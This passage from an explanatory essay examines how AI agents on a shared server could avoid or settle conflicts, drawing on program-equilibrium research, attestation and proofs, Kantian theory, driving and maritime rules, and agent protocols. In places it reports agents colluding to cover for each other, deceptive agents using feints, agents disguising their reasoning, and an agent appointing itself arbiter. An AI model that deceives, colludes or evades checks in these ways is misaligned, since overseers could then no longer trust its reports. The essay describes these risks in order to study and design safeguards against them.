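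The same researchers also varied how much information each program received about its opponent, and found that peace appeared abruptly as the information increased. When programs held only if there was at least an 80% probability that they faced an opponent they would hold against, peace required a signal based on behaviour to remove 48% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was. At 47%, every equilibrium was mutual defection. With a 50% threshold, programs could cooperate once the signal removed 14% of the uncertainty, while a 100% threshold required complete transparency.

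The usefulness of a signal depends on what it reveals, as well as how much. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other but acts differently, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the hold-or-strike game with the higher prize, both agents would then strike. Firm A could read a million lines of the builder's program and be no safer if the code that determines whether it strikes is elsewhere.

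Duclaux and colleagues see cooperation between agents mainly as a danger, because an agent that should be checking another agent's work may cover for that agent. The host of a server has a similar worry, since programs that let two tenants trust each other also let them act together against a third.

### Showing a secret only to a safe reader

So far the agents could hide only their intentions, but an agent may also have private information about its strength, which is Fearon's other main cause of war. In the earlier example, A and B dispute disk space worth 100, and each loses 10 if they fight. Now suppose that B has a hidden administrator account with probability one half. With the account, B is strong, wins a fight with probability 0.8 and can expect 70 from fighting. Without it, B wins with probability 0.4 and can expect 30. A knows these figures but not whether B has the account, and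 it makes a single offer.

If A offers 30, a weak B accepts and A keeps 70. A strong B fights, and A can expect 20 − 10 = 10. A's average is 40. Both kinds of B would accept 70, but that would leave A with only 30. So A offers 30, and the two sides fight half the time.

A strong B could avoid the fight by showing A the account. Economists have found that in many settings people who can prove a fact end up disclosing it, because others assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. But here A might use what it sees to close the account. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country with a strong army and a weak point in one of two places. Its rival does not know which, and will not risk a sneak attack on a guess. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also discover the weak point, so the country keeps them out. If the rival thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the two go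 to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which a program reveals its secret only to a program that will not exploit it. Suppose A and B submit programs with these terms: a strong B gets 75, a weak B gets 35, and A leaves the account alone. B's program shows the account only to a program that will keep these terms, and each program fights if the other breaks them. Nobody fights, A averages (25 + 65)/2 = 45 instead of 40, and both kinds of B get 5 more than before.

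A weak B would like to pass for a strong one, but it can't produce proof of strength. The mediator in the earlier example had only the parties' word, so it had to let some disputes end in a fight to deter weak parties from claiming to be strong. When parties can prove their strength, those fights are unnecessary.

For this to work without a third party, several conditions have to hold:

- Each side can read the other's program and knows that this program will really act.
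- An agent can prove its private facts and cannot fake them.
- Reading a program does not already give away the facts it protects.
- The deal gives each agent at least what it could expect if the others shared their secrets among themselves and joined forces to punish it.
- The agents agree on how likely each kind of opponent is, and they can all see a random signal that nobody controls.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under these conditions, agents can reach any deal that meets the fourth requirement, including deals that waste nothing. This is another folk theorem, so it shows only that such deals are possible, and the agents may still disagree about which one to adopt.

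The proof uses programs that recognise one another exactly, which makes them as fragile as Tennenholtz's. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore build a more robust version, modelled on Oesterheld's, in which the programs sometimes disclose and cooperate unconditionally, making them slightly exploitable. If the prize is worth 100 and the probability of unconditional cooperation is 1%, a cheat could gain at most about 2 on average, according to their formula.

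The third condition is awkward because a program's text may contain the secret it protects. One suggestion is to keep the private data in a separate module and show only the decision-making part. Another is to place copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they can read each other in full but report only what the programs decide. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton stress that the box is a security mechanism and makes no judgements, so it is neither a mediator nor an arbitrator. Both sides would still have to trust whoever built it.

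*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical, and that different developers' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton largely agree. They say that neither human institutions nor AI systems are transparent enough today, and they offer their result as an ideal to work towards.

Peaceful agents that fear each other could use this result. On the server with many tenants, 20% hostile agents were enough to make everyone fight and score 1. If the other 80% all used the strict program, they would hold when they met one another and strike only the hostile agents. Each would average 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, without needing to know how many of its neighbours were hostile.

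Conditional disclosure helps if even peaceful agents risk something by proving they are peaceful. The builder could reassure the security agent by showing its work order, but the order may reveal which files will be unprotected at two in the morning. The security agent could reveal how suspicious an action must be before it strikes, but an intruder who knew this could stay just below the threshold. Each could write its program to disclose these facts only to a program that will not attack after learning them.

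### Language models as readers and authors

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in these games by hand and studied them on paper. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs. For the reading test, they collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public software library. They gave a model the code of one strategy and asked it to predict whether that strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the code to get the correct answers.

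OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct. To check that it was not relying on helpful names, the researchers removed the comments and replaced each strategy's name, and o4-mini scored 88.0%. When they scrambled every name in the code, it still scored 84.2%. Some weaker models improved greatly when told to reason step by step, such as Mistral Small, which rose from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. The models made more mistakes with programs that act partly at random, which is a drawback for designs like Oesterheld's.

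These models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. But the test was also easier than the situation on the server would be. The opponent in the test question was harmless, while the security agent needs to know what the builder will do to the security agent itself. Nobody had written the test strategies to mislead a reader, but an intruder would carefully write its program so that the security agent misreads it.

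In the writing test, two agents, both running on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model, competed over ten programming rounds. In each programming round, each agent read its opponent's previous program, described a new strategy in plain language and turned it into a Python program. The two programs, which could also read each other's code, then played ten rounds of either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or a game in which players collect coins and can do so at each other's expense. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

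Each agent had one of three aims: to score as much as possible, to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, or to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The honest agents relied heavily on countermeasures and imitation, so honesty did not leave them defenceless. Because one model wrote all the programs, each deceiver faced an opponent about as clever as itself, and the result is only weak evidence about what happens when a strong model tries to fool a weak one.

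*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs. An agent would then act on a model's reading of the other program instead of on a proof. This extends the idea to programs too complicated for proofs, but an agent that relies on a reading that is only likely to be right can make mistakes that a program that requires proof cannot.

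Language models can also help to find the proofs. In Duclaux and colleagues' study, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of a library of about 159,000 lines in Lean, a programming language whose software checks mathematical proofs. The work took about two months. Most of the lines establish the logic itself, and about 20,000 cover the pairings of the 12 programs. The software checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote a proof. In principle, firm B's builder could give the security agent a proof of its own good behaviour, and the security agent could check it. But the proofs so far concern programs a few lines long, and nobody can yet write one for an agent that runs on a large language model.

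## Which disputes would remain even with inspection?

Nobody can yet prove how an agent built on a large language model will behave, but other agents can learn a good deal about it. The security agent might find out who the builder is, what it is allowed to do, what it has done, what reasoning it wrote down and which model it runs on.

### What one agent can learn about another

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identities of a trained model, an agent configured with instructions and tools, and a running process. Certificates for running processes are the most developed. Such a certificate could prove that the process rewriting the library belongs to firm B, but not what the process will do next. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adds that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. Many agents have no credentials of their own.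 *AI Identity* cites a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys, and a log that records only a shared key cannot show which agent used it.

The builder may also carry a signed grant that traces its authority back to firm B. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for such grants, works well when a firm authorises one agent directly, but it doesn't cover cases where that agent passes its authority to another. If the builder took its orders from a planning agent, the security agent could not use the standard to check that anyone at firm B had approved those orders. A permission also shows only what the builder may do, not what it intends to do, because the same administrator rights let it update the library and lock the security agent out.

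An action log shows what the builder has done if nobody has altered it. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined five protocols, the shared rules by which agents find each other, exchange messages or call tools. They found that none fully supports a tamper-evident log for reconstructing decisions. One uses a blockchain, which makes its entries hard to alter, but it records registrations, ratings and validations, not changes to files on a server. An agent with administrator rights might therefore be able to edit the record of its own conduct. Reading the log is also risky, because the AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) warns that material defensive agents examine can turn them against their own users.

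An agent's written reasoning can show what it considered, but does not reliably predict what it will do. Some agents in the turf war over mathematics problems also disguised their reasoning.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, identify which network is running. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can give different outputs even on the same input. The weights also do not contain the agent's orders. The three agents in the backend experiment had identical weights, but none of them could have learned from this which programming language the others had orders to use.

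### How attestation works

The security agent also needs to know that the program it read is the one that is running. Attestation is technical proof of this. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The program loads into an enclave, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else.
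2. As it loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code does.
3. When the program gives an answer, the hardware signs a document containing that fingerprint and another one of the input and the answer.
4. The reader checks the signature with the hardware or cloud provider's public key, and compares the code's fingerprint with one computed from the published program.

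Jin and colleagues used this to prove that a public safety filter had checked an agent's replies, while keeping the agent's own instructions secret. They altered the filter, the signed document or the reply in 210 trials, and verification detected every alteration. Running inside the enclave made the work 25% to 38% slower, and the machine cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent, which two firms could afford. But one of the filters recognised only 54% of the unsafe material in their test, and they warn that proving a filter ran does not prove safety.

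*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the evidence also depends on trust in the hardware's maker and describes the software as it was at launch. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a fingerprint means little to a reader who has never seen the code. If firm B keeps its program secret, firm A learns only that some program ran unaltered. An auditor could inspect the code in private and vouch for its fingerprint, but then the firms need a third party, though only to certify the program, not to decide a dispute.

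Some designs cover more of the agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the model, the tools and a fingerprint of the agent's standing instructions before each run, though only in a simulation. It does not recheck agents that a request reaches later. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes checking whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it is authorised to do. Rewriting the library would presumably fit the builder's job, but locking out a neighbour would not. Somebody still has to translate the job into constraints, and firm A might dispute the translation.

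### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof of computation does not rely on a chip maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method in which the operator publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, restates the model's calculation as a huge set of equations, and proves that it knows values that satisfy them all. If the proof is zero-knowledge, someone checking it learns nothing else about the private values, such as the weights.

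Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for long replies. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a reply of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days if each token needed a separate proof. Newer systems can prove a whole passage at once. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as the model's own calculation. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg also describes, handles a 400-billion-parameter model and hides the model's weights, but by default each proof checks only one token. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) report proving a complete run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and checking the proof in 0.28 seconds.

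The model covered by a proof may differ from the one a firm would normally use. Sable needs a version that calculates only with whole numbers, and its most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the working model unchanged and checks random samples of its calculation instead. With the default settings, an operator could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

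A proof also doesn't establish that what the model read was true. It could show that the builder's model concluded from a certain work order that it should rewrite the library, but not that the order was genuine. A minute and a half is also a long time to wait for a proof when a security agent is watching files change. The proofs would be more useful the next morning, when the firms compare their reports.

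Even a perfect proof of what the builder did last night can't establish what it will do tonight. That depends on its new instructions, the files and messages it finds and, if the model's output is partly random, on chance. The security agent could run a copy of the builder, but would have to guess tonight's instructions, files and messages.

### What it costs to be readable

Inspection gives others information they can use against an agent. Jin and colleagues note that because their safety filter is public, a malicious developer can look for ways around it. They also say developers treat an agent's instructions as trade secrets. Firm B may have good reasons to hide its builder's instructions even if they contain nothing hostile.

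Repeated inspection can reveal what a single inspection would not. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Song finds that even a missing proof can reveal information. If a system sometimes fails to produce a proof for reasons that depend on hidden parts of the calculation, an observer who asks often enough can learn about those parts.

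The stronger side may also demand to inspect without being inspected. In the earlier dispute over disk space, B had a hidden administrator account half of the time. If only A can inspect, it learns whether B has the account and offers exactly what B could expect from a fight, which is 70 with the account and 30 without. Nobody fights, but A takes the whole gain from avoiding a fight. Its average rises from 40 to 50, and B gains nothing. If A also closes the account before making its offer, it can offer 30 every time and still avoid a fight, and a B that had the account loses 40.

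### What full inspection does to the three defects

Suppose inspection had none of these limits or drawbacks, and the two agents read everything about each other and found only good will. James Madison wrote, "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Kavka (1995) disagrees in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, and Baxley suggests that even "Kantian angels" need a state to guarantee their external freedom. Other philosophers think that people who always complied with justice would not need one.

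Kant took both sides on this question. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* quotes earlier lectures in which he said that a civil state would be unnecessary if all people had the same good will and the same insight into right. Full inspection can confirm that two agents have the same good will, but it does not give them the same insight. Ripstein does not discuss agents that can read each other, so extending his account of the three defects to them is an inference.

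Inspection helps most with assurance. The strict program, which holds only if it can prove that its neighbour will hold, does not have to rely on the neighbour's honesty. But Ripstein requires more than reliable prediction, because on his reading of Kant, people owe one another restraint only under a system that restrains everyone alike. Two programs that each hold only if the other does come close to such a system between themselves. This is an inference, and a Kantian could object that the arrangement still depends on what two private firms happened to choose.

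Assurance in Kant's sense also includes a remedy. Ripstein gives the example of a miner who loses his bearings and follows a coal seam under his neighbour's land. The neighbour can recover what she lost even though he meant no harm. If the builder's update destroys firm A's files through a fault that neither agent foresaw, reading the builder's program won't restore them. The firms could write programs that pay for damage automatically, but something would still have to establish that the builder caused it. Inspection can therefore provide assurance against a deliberate attack while the inspected programs keep running, but it cannot by itself repair an accident.

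Inspection does much less about unilateral choice. Kant describes acquiring something in three stages: taking control of it, giving a sign that others are to keep away, and having the authority of a general will that binds everyone. Inspection makes the sign unmistakable, since the security agent can read that the builder has reserved the library until six and intends to release it then. But inspection does not supply the authority of a general will, and neither would an agreement between the two firms, which could not bind a third tenant. Ripstein makes the general point about conventions, and applying it to readable programs is an inference.

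Inspection does the least to fix the defect of indeterminacy. Ripstein imagines someone who shouts and startles a person standing on the edge of a cliff, without touching her. Counting the air molecules that the shout pushed towards her would not settle whether it wronged her. He holds that such disputes do not come from missing information. Good intentions do not settle them either, because if doing one's best were enough, one person's rights would depend on another's abilities and judgement. If he is right, inspection cannot remove these disputes, because it provides only information about facts and intentions. It can still shorten them by ending any argument about what happened.

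### Two transparent agents and one shared file

An invented case shows what agents could still dispute after inspection. The server's terms let a tenant stop any process that "threatens" its services. The builder wants to rewrite one file in the shared library to close a security hole. Both agents have read each other's programs and tested the new file, and they agree on every fact. The rewrite would protect both firms from intruders, but it has a 2% chance of halting firm A's billing service for an hour.

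The security agent counts as a threat any change that might interrupt a service without its owner's consent, while the builder counts only changes that will probably do more harm than good. Both definitions are sensible, and each agent can see that the other is sincere. If each runs a copy of the other, the security agent learns that the builder will rewrite the file, and the builder learns that the security agent will stop the rewrite. They can predict the fight exactly and still disagree about who would be the aggressor.

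Programs that make peace by reading each other would not help here, because their game comes with two actions already labelled "hold" and "strike". Suppose both firms install the strict program, the most cautious of the peaceful designs. Firm A has labelled the rewrite a strike, so its program finds no proof that the builder will hold, and stops the rewrite. Firm B has labelled stopping the rewrite a strike, so its program strikes back. The programs fight because the firms labelled the actions differently. This is an inference from how the games are set up, not a published theorem.

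The agents could still bargain. Ripstein accepts that intelligent and calm parties may see that both would lose by escalating. The builder might wait until firm A's quietest hour, or firm B might offer to cover the cost of an interruption. But such a deal covers one file on one night. It does not settle whether the security agent would have been entitled to stop the rewrite, and the agents will disagree again over the next file.

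A more exact rule would prevent some of this. The terms could forbid any change with more than a 1% chance of interrupting a neighbour's service, which would decide this case against the builder. Ripstein agrees that more specific rules make disagreement less likely, but unanticipated events can bring it back. The parties might disagree about whether a service has been interrupted if it slows to a tenth of its normal speed without stopping. Or the builder might rewrite ten files, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing an interruption. The rule does not specify whether these count as ten permitted changes or as one forbidden change with a risk of nearly 5%.

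### Is an agreed procedure an arbiter?

The firms could agree in advance on a procedure for settling such questions, and each could check that the other's agent will follow it. Whether they have avoided using an arbiter depends on what the procedure does. Kant and Ripstein do not classify such procedures, so the answer is again an inference.

The agents might use a procedure that needs no judgement, such as tossing a coin or always making whoever wants a change wait a day. These rules decide who gives way without deciding whether the rewrite was a threat, so the agents can apply them without a third party. But a coin is as likely to favour an outrageous claim as a reasonable one, and a day's wait is dangerous if intruders are about to exploit the security hole. The firms will probably want exceptions for frivolous claims and emergencies, and someone then has to judge what counts as either.

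Suppose instead that the firms choose a language model to read both agents' arguments and rule on whether the rewrite is a threat. Each agent runs an identical copy, with any random choices fixed in advance so that both copies give the same answer, and attestation shows that nobody has altered them. The model is still an arbiter, even though the agents run it themselves and no outside company takes part, because it applies a vague rule to a disputed case, as a judge does, and its answer counts even though one side thinks it is wrong. If the agents' programs make them obey that answer, the model is also an arbitrator whose rulings the parties themselves enforce.

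An exact formula, such as the 1% limit, is an intermediate case. The people who wrote it already made the judgment, so the agents need no arbiter as long as they agree on how it applies.

Inspection makes a private arbiter easier to set up, because each side can check beforehand that the other will comply. It does not protect the arrangement against a firm that replaces its agent the next day, and it gives the arbiter no authority over other tenants. The parties can also disagree about the procedure, such as whether the chosen model may consider late evidence.

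Today's protocols provide little support for such an arrangement. Kang and Diponegoro found that one of the five lets agents propose, accept, reject and counter an offer, but none has a built-in way to vote on a disputed decision or pass it to a person. Agents can ask for either in an ordinary message, but their developers would first have to agree on what the messages mean and who must answer them.

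## Which rules of conduct could prevent or decide these disputes?

In the last example, two cautious programs fought because their firms had labelled the same actions differently. A rule of conduct can settle such labels before anyone acts. Drivers, for example, keep to one side of the road without negotiating with each oncoming car, and if two collide head-on, it is usually clear which one was on the wrong side.

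### Laws designed in advance

Moshe Tennenholtz, who later devised the exact-copy program, and Yoav Shoham applied this idea to artificial agents in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995). They define a social law as a set of restrictions that a designer places on the agents beforehand, ruling out some of the actions an agent could otherwise take in each situation. Agents then don't have to negotiate whenever their paths cross, because each can rely on the others to stay within the restrictions.

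Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful only if it leaves the agents enough freedom to reach their goals. A law that forbade all movement would prevent every collision, but it would fail this test because no robot could do any work. The designer lists the states that matter, such as a robot standing at the loading bay or at its charger. The law must leave each agent a way to get from any of these states to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. Finding such a law is NP-complete in their general model, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

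Suppose 24 tenants share the library on the server, and a law gives each of them one hour a day to change it. No two updates can clash, and the security agent can treat any change outside the timetable as a violation. But a tenant that discovers a security hole just after its hour ends must wait 23 hours to close it, unless the law makes an exception for emergencies. Somebody would then have to judge whether each case was an emergency.

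This approach also assumes that the agents obey, and whether anyone can ensure that depends on who controls them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent and can impose a social law. In the second, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. In the third, an open environment, no central authority governs the agents, and an agent may meet others that never accepted its rules.

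### A formula for blame on the road

Self-driving cars share the road with drivers they can't negotiate with. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed rules for these cars in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), express the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematical terms. They are meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They don't guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop other cars from hitting it.

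The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The rear car must keep far enough back to stop in time even if the front car suddenly brakes hard. The minimum safe distance is:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* is the front car's. The rear car's response time is *t*, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

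Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car might accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, its gentlest braking is 4 m/s², and the front car's hardest braking is 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second before it starts to brake, then needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

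The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 43 m |
| Response time of 1.5 seconds | 83 m |
| Rain halves both cars' braking | 76 m |
| No limit on how hard the front car can brake | 68 m |

When the distance falls below the safe minimum, the situation counts as dangerous, and RSS prescribes a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time, then must brake at *b* or more until the distance is safe again. The front car may brake too, but no harder than *B*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that responds this way never hits the front car, provided the front car stays within its limit and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses software that checks mathematical proofs to confirm that no collisions occur in the direction of travel.

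Blame falls on whoever failed to respond properly. If the rear car in the example was following at 30 metres without braking, it is responsible for hitting a front car that braked at 8 m/s². But suppose it was following at the minimum distance and the front car braked at 10 m/s², stopping in 20 metres instead of 25. If the rear car hit it despite doing everything the rules required, the front car would be responsible.

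RSS also determines which car created the danger when one cuts in front of another. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which of these happened last. Suppose a car swerves into a lane 20 metres ahead of another car. They were already too close lengthwise, which was harmless while they were in separate lanes. The swerve made them too close sideways as well, so the car that swerved has to stop moving sideways. If it doesn't and they crash, it is responsible, even if the other car hit it from behind.

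If another car fails to respond properly, a car that has done nothing wrong must still take evasive action if it can do so without breaching its duties to other cars. The same principle limits priority at junctions. A driver with a green light may not hit a car stuck in the junction if there is enough distance to stop. A car must also let a pedestrian cross against a red light if she steps out while it is still at a safe distance, but it is not responsible if she steps out when it is too close to stop.

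All these duties concern how a car moves. The rules give it no power to disable another car, so it can defend itself only by braking or steering. This limit also helps to keep its duties consistent. If it must slow down for several neighbours, it follows the strictest requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that adding a duty to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind could easily create a contradiction, because a car might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the one in front. A security agent would face a similar contradiction if it had to stop every suspicious process and also keep all its neighbours' services running.

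### Objections to the formula, and its use today

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as permitting assertive driving but forbidding aggressive driving, and points out that the line between them depends on what a society accepts. The formula can't determine how hard a driver should expect the car in front to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

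A fixed value may also be wrong for the conditions. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reports that braking ability and friction vary so much that values chosen when a car is designed are either unsafe or too cautious on the road. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS as widely adopted but its distances as intentionally conservative. Larger distances are safer but hinder traffic flow, the trade-off that Shoham and Tennenholtz identified.

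The rules also depend on accurate perception. As *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead cannot be guaranteed to keep a safe distance. Similarly, a security agent that mistakes an update for an attack cannot be guaranteed to follow the rules on self-defence.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) objects that RSS assigns responsibility without explicitly considering causation. It proposes measuring how far one agent's action reduces another's safe options. For example, a robot might cut across a pedestrian's path, leaving only 20% of her possible movements safe, when 80% would have been safe if it had moved as expected. The robot's score would be (80 − 20)/80 = 0.75, where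 1 means that no safe option is left. George and colleagues call an action courteous if it increases the other agent's safe options, which gives it a negative score.

But this measure still needs a rule for how the robot was expected to move, because an agent that does what was expected scores zero, however little room it leaves others. George and colleagues suggest that RSS could supply the expected move. Firm A and firm B would disagree about what the builder was expected to do. If it was expected to leave the library alone, its update reduced the security agent's options, but if it was expected to maintain the library, its score is zero.

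RSS has influenced both standards and products. In 2022 IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, issued a standard for automated driving. It sets minimum assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave, according to the IEEE working group's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. The group has since completed an amendment and a guide to applying the standard. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Gains Traction Worldwide* says that one of the company's vice presidents chaired the effort to write the standard. Mobileye's *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* (2026) names RSS as one of two safety frameworks behind the company's driverless system. Both Mobileye documents are the developer's own accounts. RSS and the standard concern the design of cars, and a court deciding who must pay for a crash would still apply the law of its country.

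### When a ship with priority may act

The *International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (1972) deal more directly with the moment when a party that has priority may protect itself. If the courses of two power-driven vessels cross and there is a risk of collision, the one that sees the other on its right must keep out of the way. It is called the give-way vessel, and the other is the stand-on vessel. Rule 17 tells the stand-on vessel what to do as the danger grows:

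1. At first, it must keep its course and speed.
2. It may manoeuvre to avoid a collision as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action.
3. It must act once the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

The duty to hold course lets the other crew predict where the stand-on vessel will be. If both ships manoeuvre at once, each may undo the other's attempt to avoid a collision. For this reason, a power-driven stand-on vessel that acts early in a crossing should, if possible, not turn left for a ship on its left. The give-way vessel will probably turn right to pass behind it, so a left turn would bring the two towards each other.

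Before 1972, the regulations required the stand-on vessel to hold course until the final stage. The current rule lets it act earlier, before the danger is as imminent as some versions of the law of self-defence require. The give-way vessel must still keep out of the way, even if the stand-on vessel acts. A vessel in sight of another must give at least five short blasts on its whistle if it doubts that the other is doing enough to avoid a collision.

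A similar rule for the server might have prevented the fight. The security agent would first leave the builder alone and ask what it was doing. If it got no adequate answer, it could suspend the builder's processes, and it would have to do so once nothing else could save firm A's files. The rule would work only if the two firms agreed on which agent had priority. At sea, priority usually depends on the ships' positions and types, which both crews can observe, but the right to change a shared library depends on permissions that the other agent may not know about.

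The regulations give no distance at which the other ship's failure becomes "apparent", so captains can adapt to the weather and the size of their ships. But after a collision, a court may have to decide whether one of them acted too early or too late. Rule 17 also doesn't apply when fog prevents the ships from seeing each other. Neither ship then has the right to stand on, and a ship that detects another by radar alone must take avoiding action in good time if there is a risk of collision. The agents in the backend experiment were at first in a similar position, since none knew the others existed.

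### What Wikipedia's bots were doing

Volunteers run programs, called bots, that make routine edits to Wikipedia. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues studied how often these bots undid one another's edits between 2001 and 2010. In the English edition, the average bot reversed other bots' edits 105 times over the ten years, while the average human editor reversed other people's edits three times. The paper interprets many of the reversals between bots as conflicts, some of which lasted for years.

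Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker repeated the analysis the same year, but also examined what the edits were for. They concluded that the great majority were routine work and often amounted to cooperation. For example, when editors rename an article, bots update the links that redirect readers from its old titles. If the editors later restore the original name, another bot changes the links back. In the record, one bot undoes another's work, but both were correct when they acted and neither opposed the other.

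In any dispute between agents, a log showing that one program reversed another's changes a hundred times is not enough to establish that they were in conflict. A security agent that counted reversals as attacks would have wrongly identified thousands of attackers on Wikipedia.

People also supervise the bots. On the English Wikipedia, volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group review each proposed task, usually after a trial, before a bot may carry it out. Each bot's operator is responsible for what it does, and an administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. Approval also gives other editors a public description of the bot's job. The security agent had no such description of the builder's job when it saw the builder rewriting files. Mistakes on Wikipedia are easy to undo because the site keeps old versions of its pages. The same arrangement would be riskier if a bot could delete the only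 copy of a database.

### Announcing an action before taking it

Bot approval covers a whole task in advance, but agents on a shared server may also need to know what the others are about to do. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents with different principals. In its stricter mode, an agent must announce its intention before it changes anything, which the basic mode only recommends. The announcement states the agent's objective, the files or other resources it will touch, its priority and how long the announcement remains valid.

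A program called the coordinator receives the announcements and compares them. If two agents plan to change the same file, it sends both a conflict report, which each can accept or dispute. The rules can also require an agent to get the coordinator's permission before making a change, or let it act first and report afterwards. Qian and colleagues recommend requiring permission first when the agents come from different organisations.

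If nobody resolves the conflict within a set time, the coordinator automatically and temporarily rejects further changes to the disputed files. This freeze protects firm A from an update it hasn't accepted, but it could also leave a security hole open, and it gives an agent that prefers the existing version little reason to compromise.

Participants can refer a conflict to a person or to another agent that the session's rules have appointed as arbiter. An agent can't appoint itself, because the coordinator ignores requests for roles that the rules don't grant. Qian and colleagues added this check because in early drafts an agent could declare itself the arbiter and approve its own decisions. However, participants with the owner role may also resolve a conflict before anyone escalates it, so an owner might still decide its own case unless the session's rules prevent it.

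In one demonstration, a security agent planned to fix a bug in two files of a web application, while a second agent planned to remove duplicated code from the same two files and a third. The coordinator reported the overlap before either agent had changed anything. When asked separately, both agents said the security fix should go first. The second agent later submitted changes based on the old files. The coordinator rejected them, and the agent redid its work on the new versions. Both agents ran on Claude models, which may have made it easier for them to agree.

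In another test, three agents using MPAC reviewed a set of code changes in 27 seconds, compared with 132 seconds when they worked one after another with a human mediator. This was a single run, and part of the gain came from letting the agents work at the same time, so the result is weak evidence on whether announcements prevent fights.

Under MPAC, the builder would have told the security agent that its rewrite was planned, but it could have given a false reason. An intruder could also ignore the requirement to announce itself. Announcements still help, because an unannounced bulk rewrite is more suspicious on a server where honest agents always announce theirs. The requirement is harder to apply to defence than to updates, which can wait for approval, because a real intruder may do its damage before a coordinator approves a countermeasure.

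MPAC assumes that the coordinator is honest and that participants generally follow the rules. The coordinator is also a single point of failure, and agents must stop changing shared data if it goes down. Qian and colleagues describe MPAC as a draft and do not ask anyone to use it in production yet. Kang and Diponegoro examined five other protocols and found that nobody had proposed rules for voting or for passing decisions to a person in one of them, A2A, although developers could extend it with such rules.

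### When striking back is a crime

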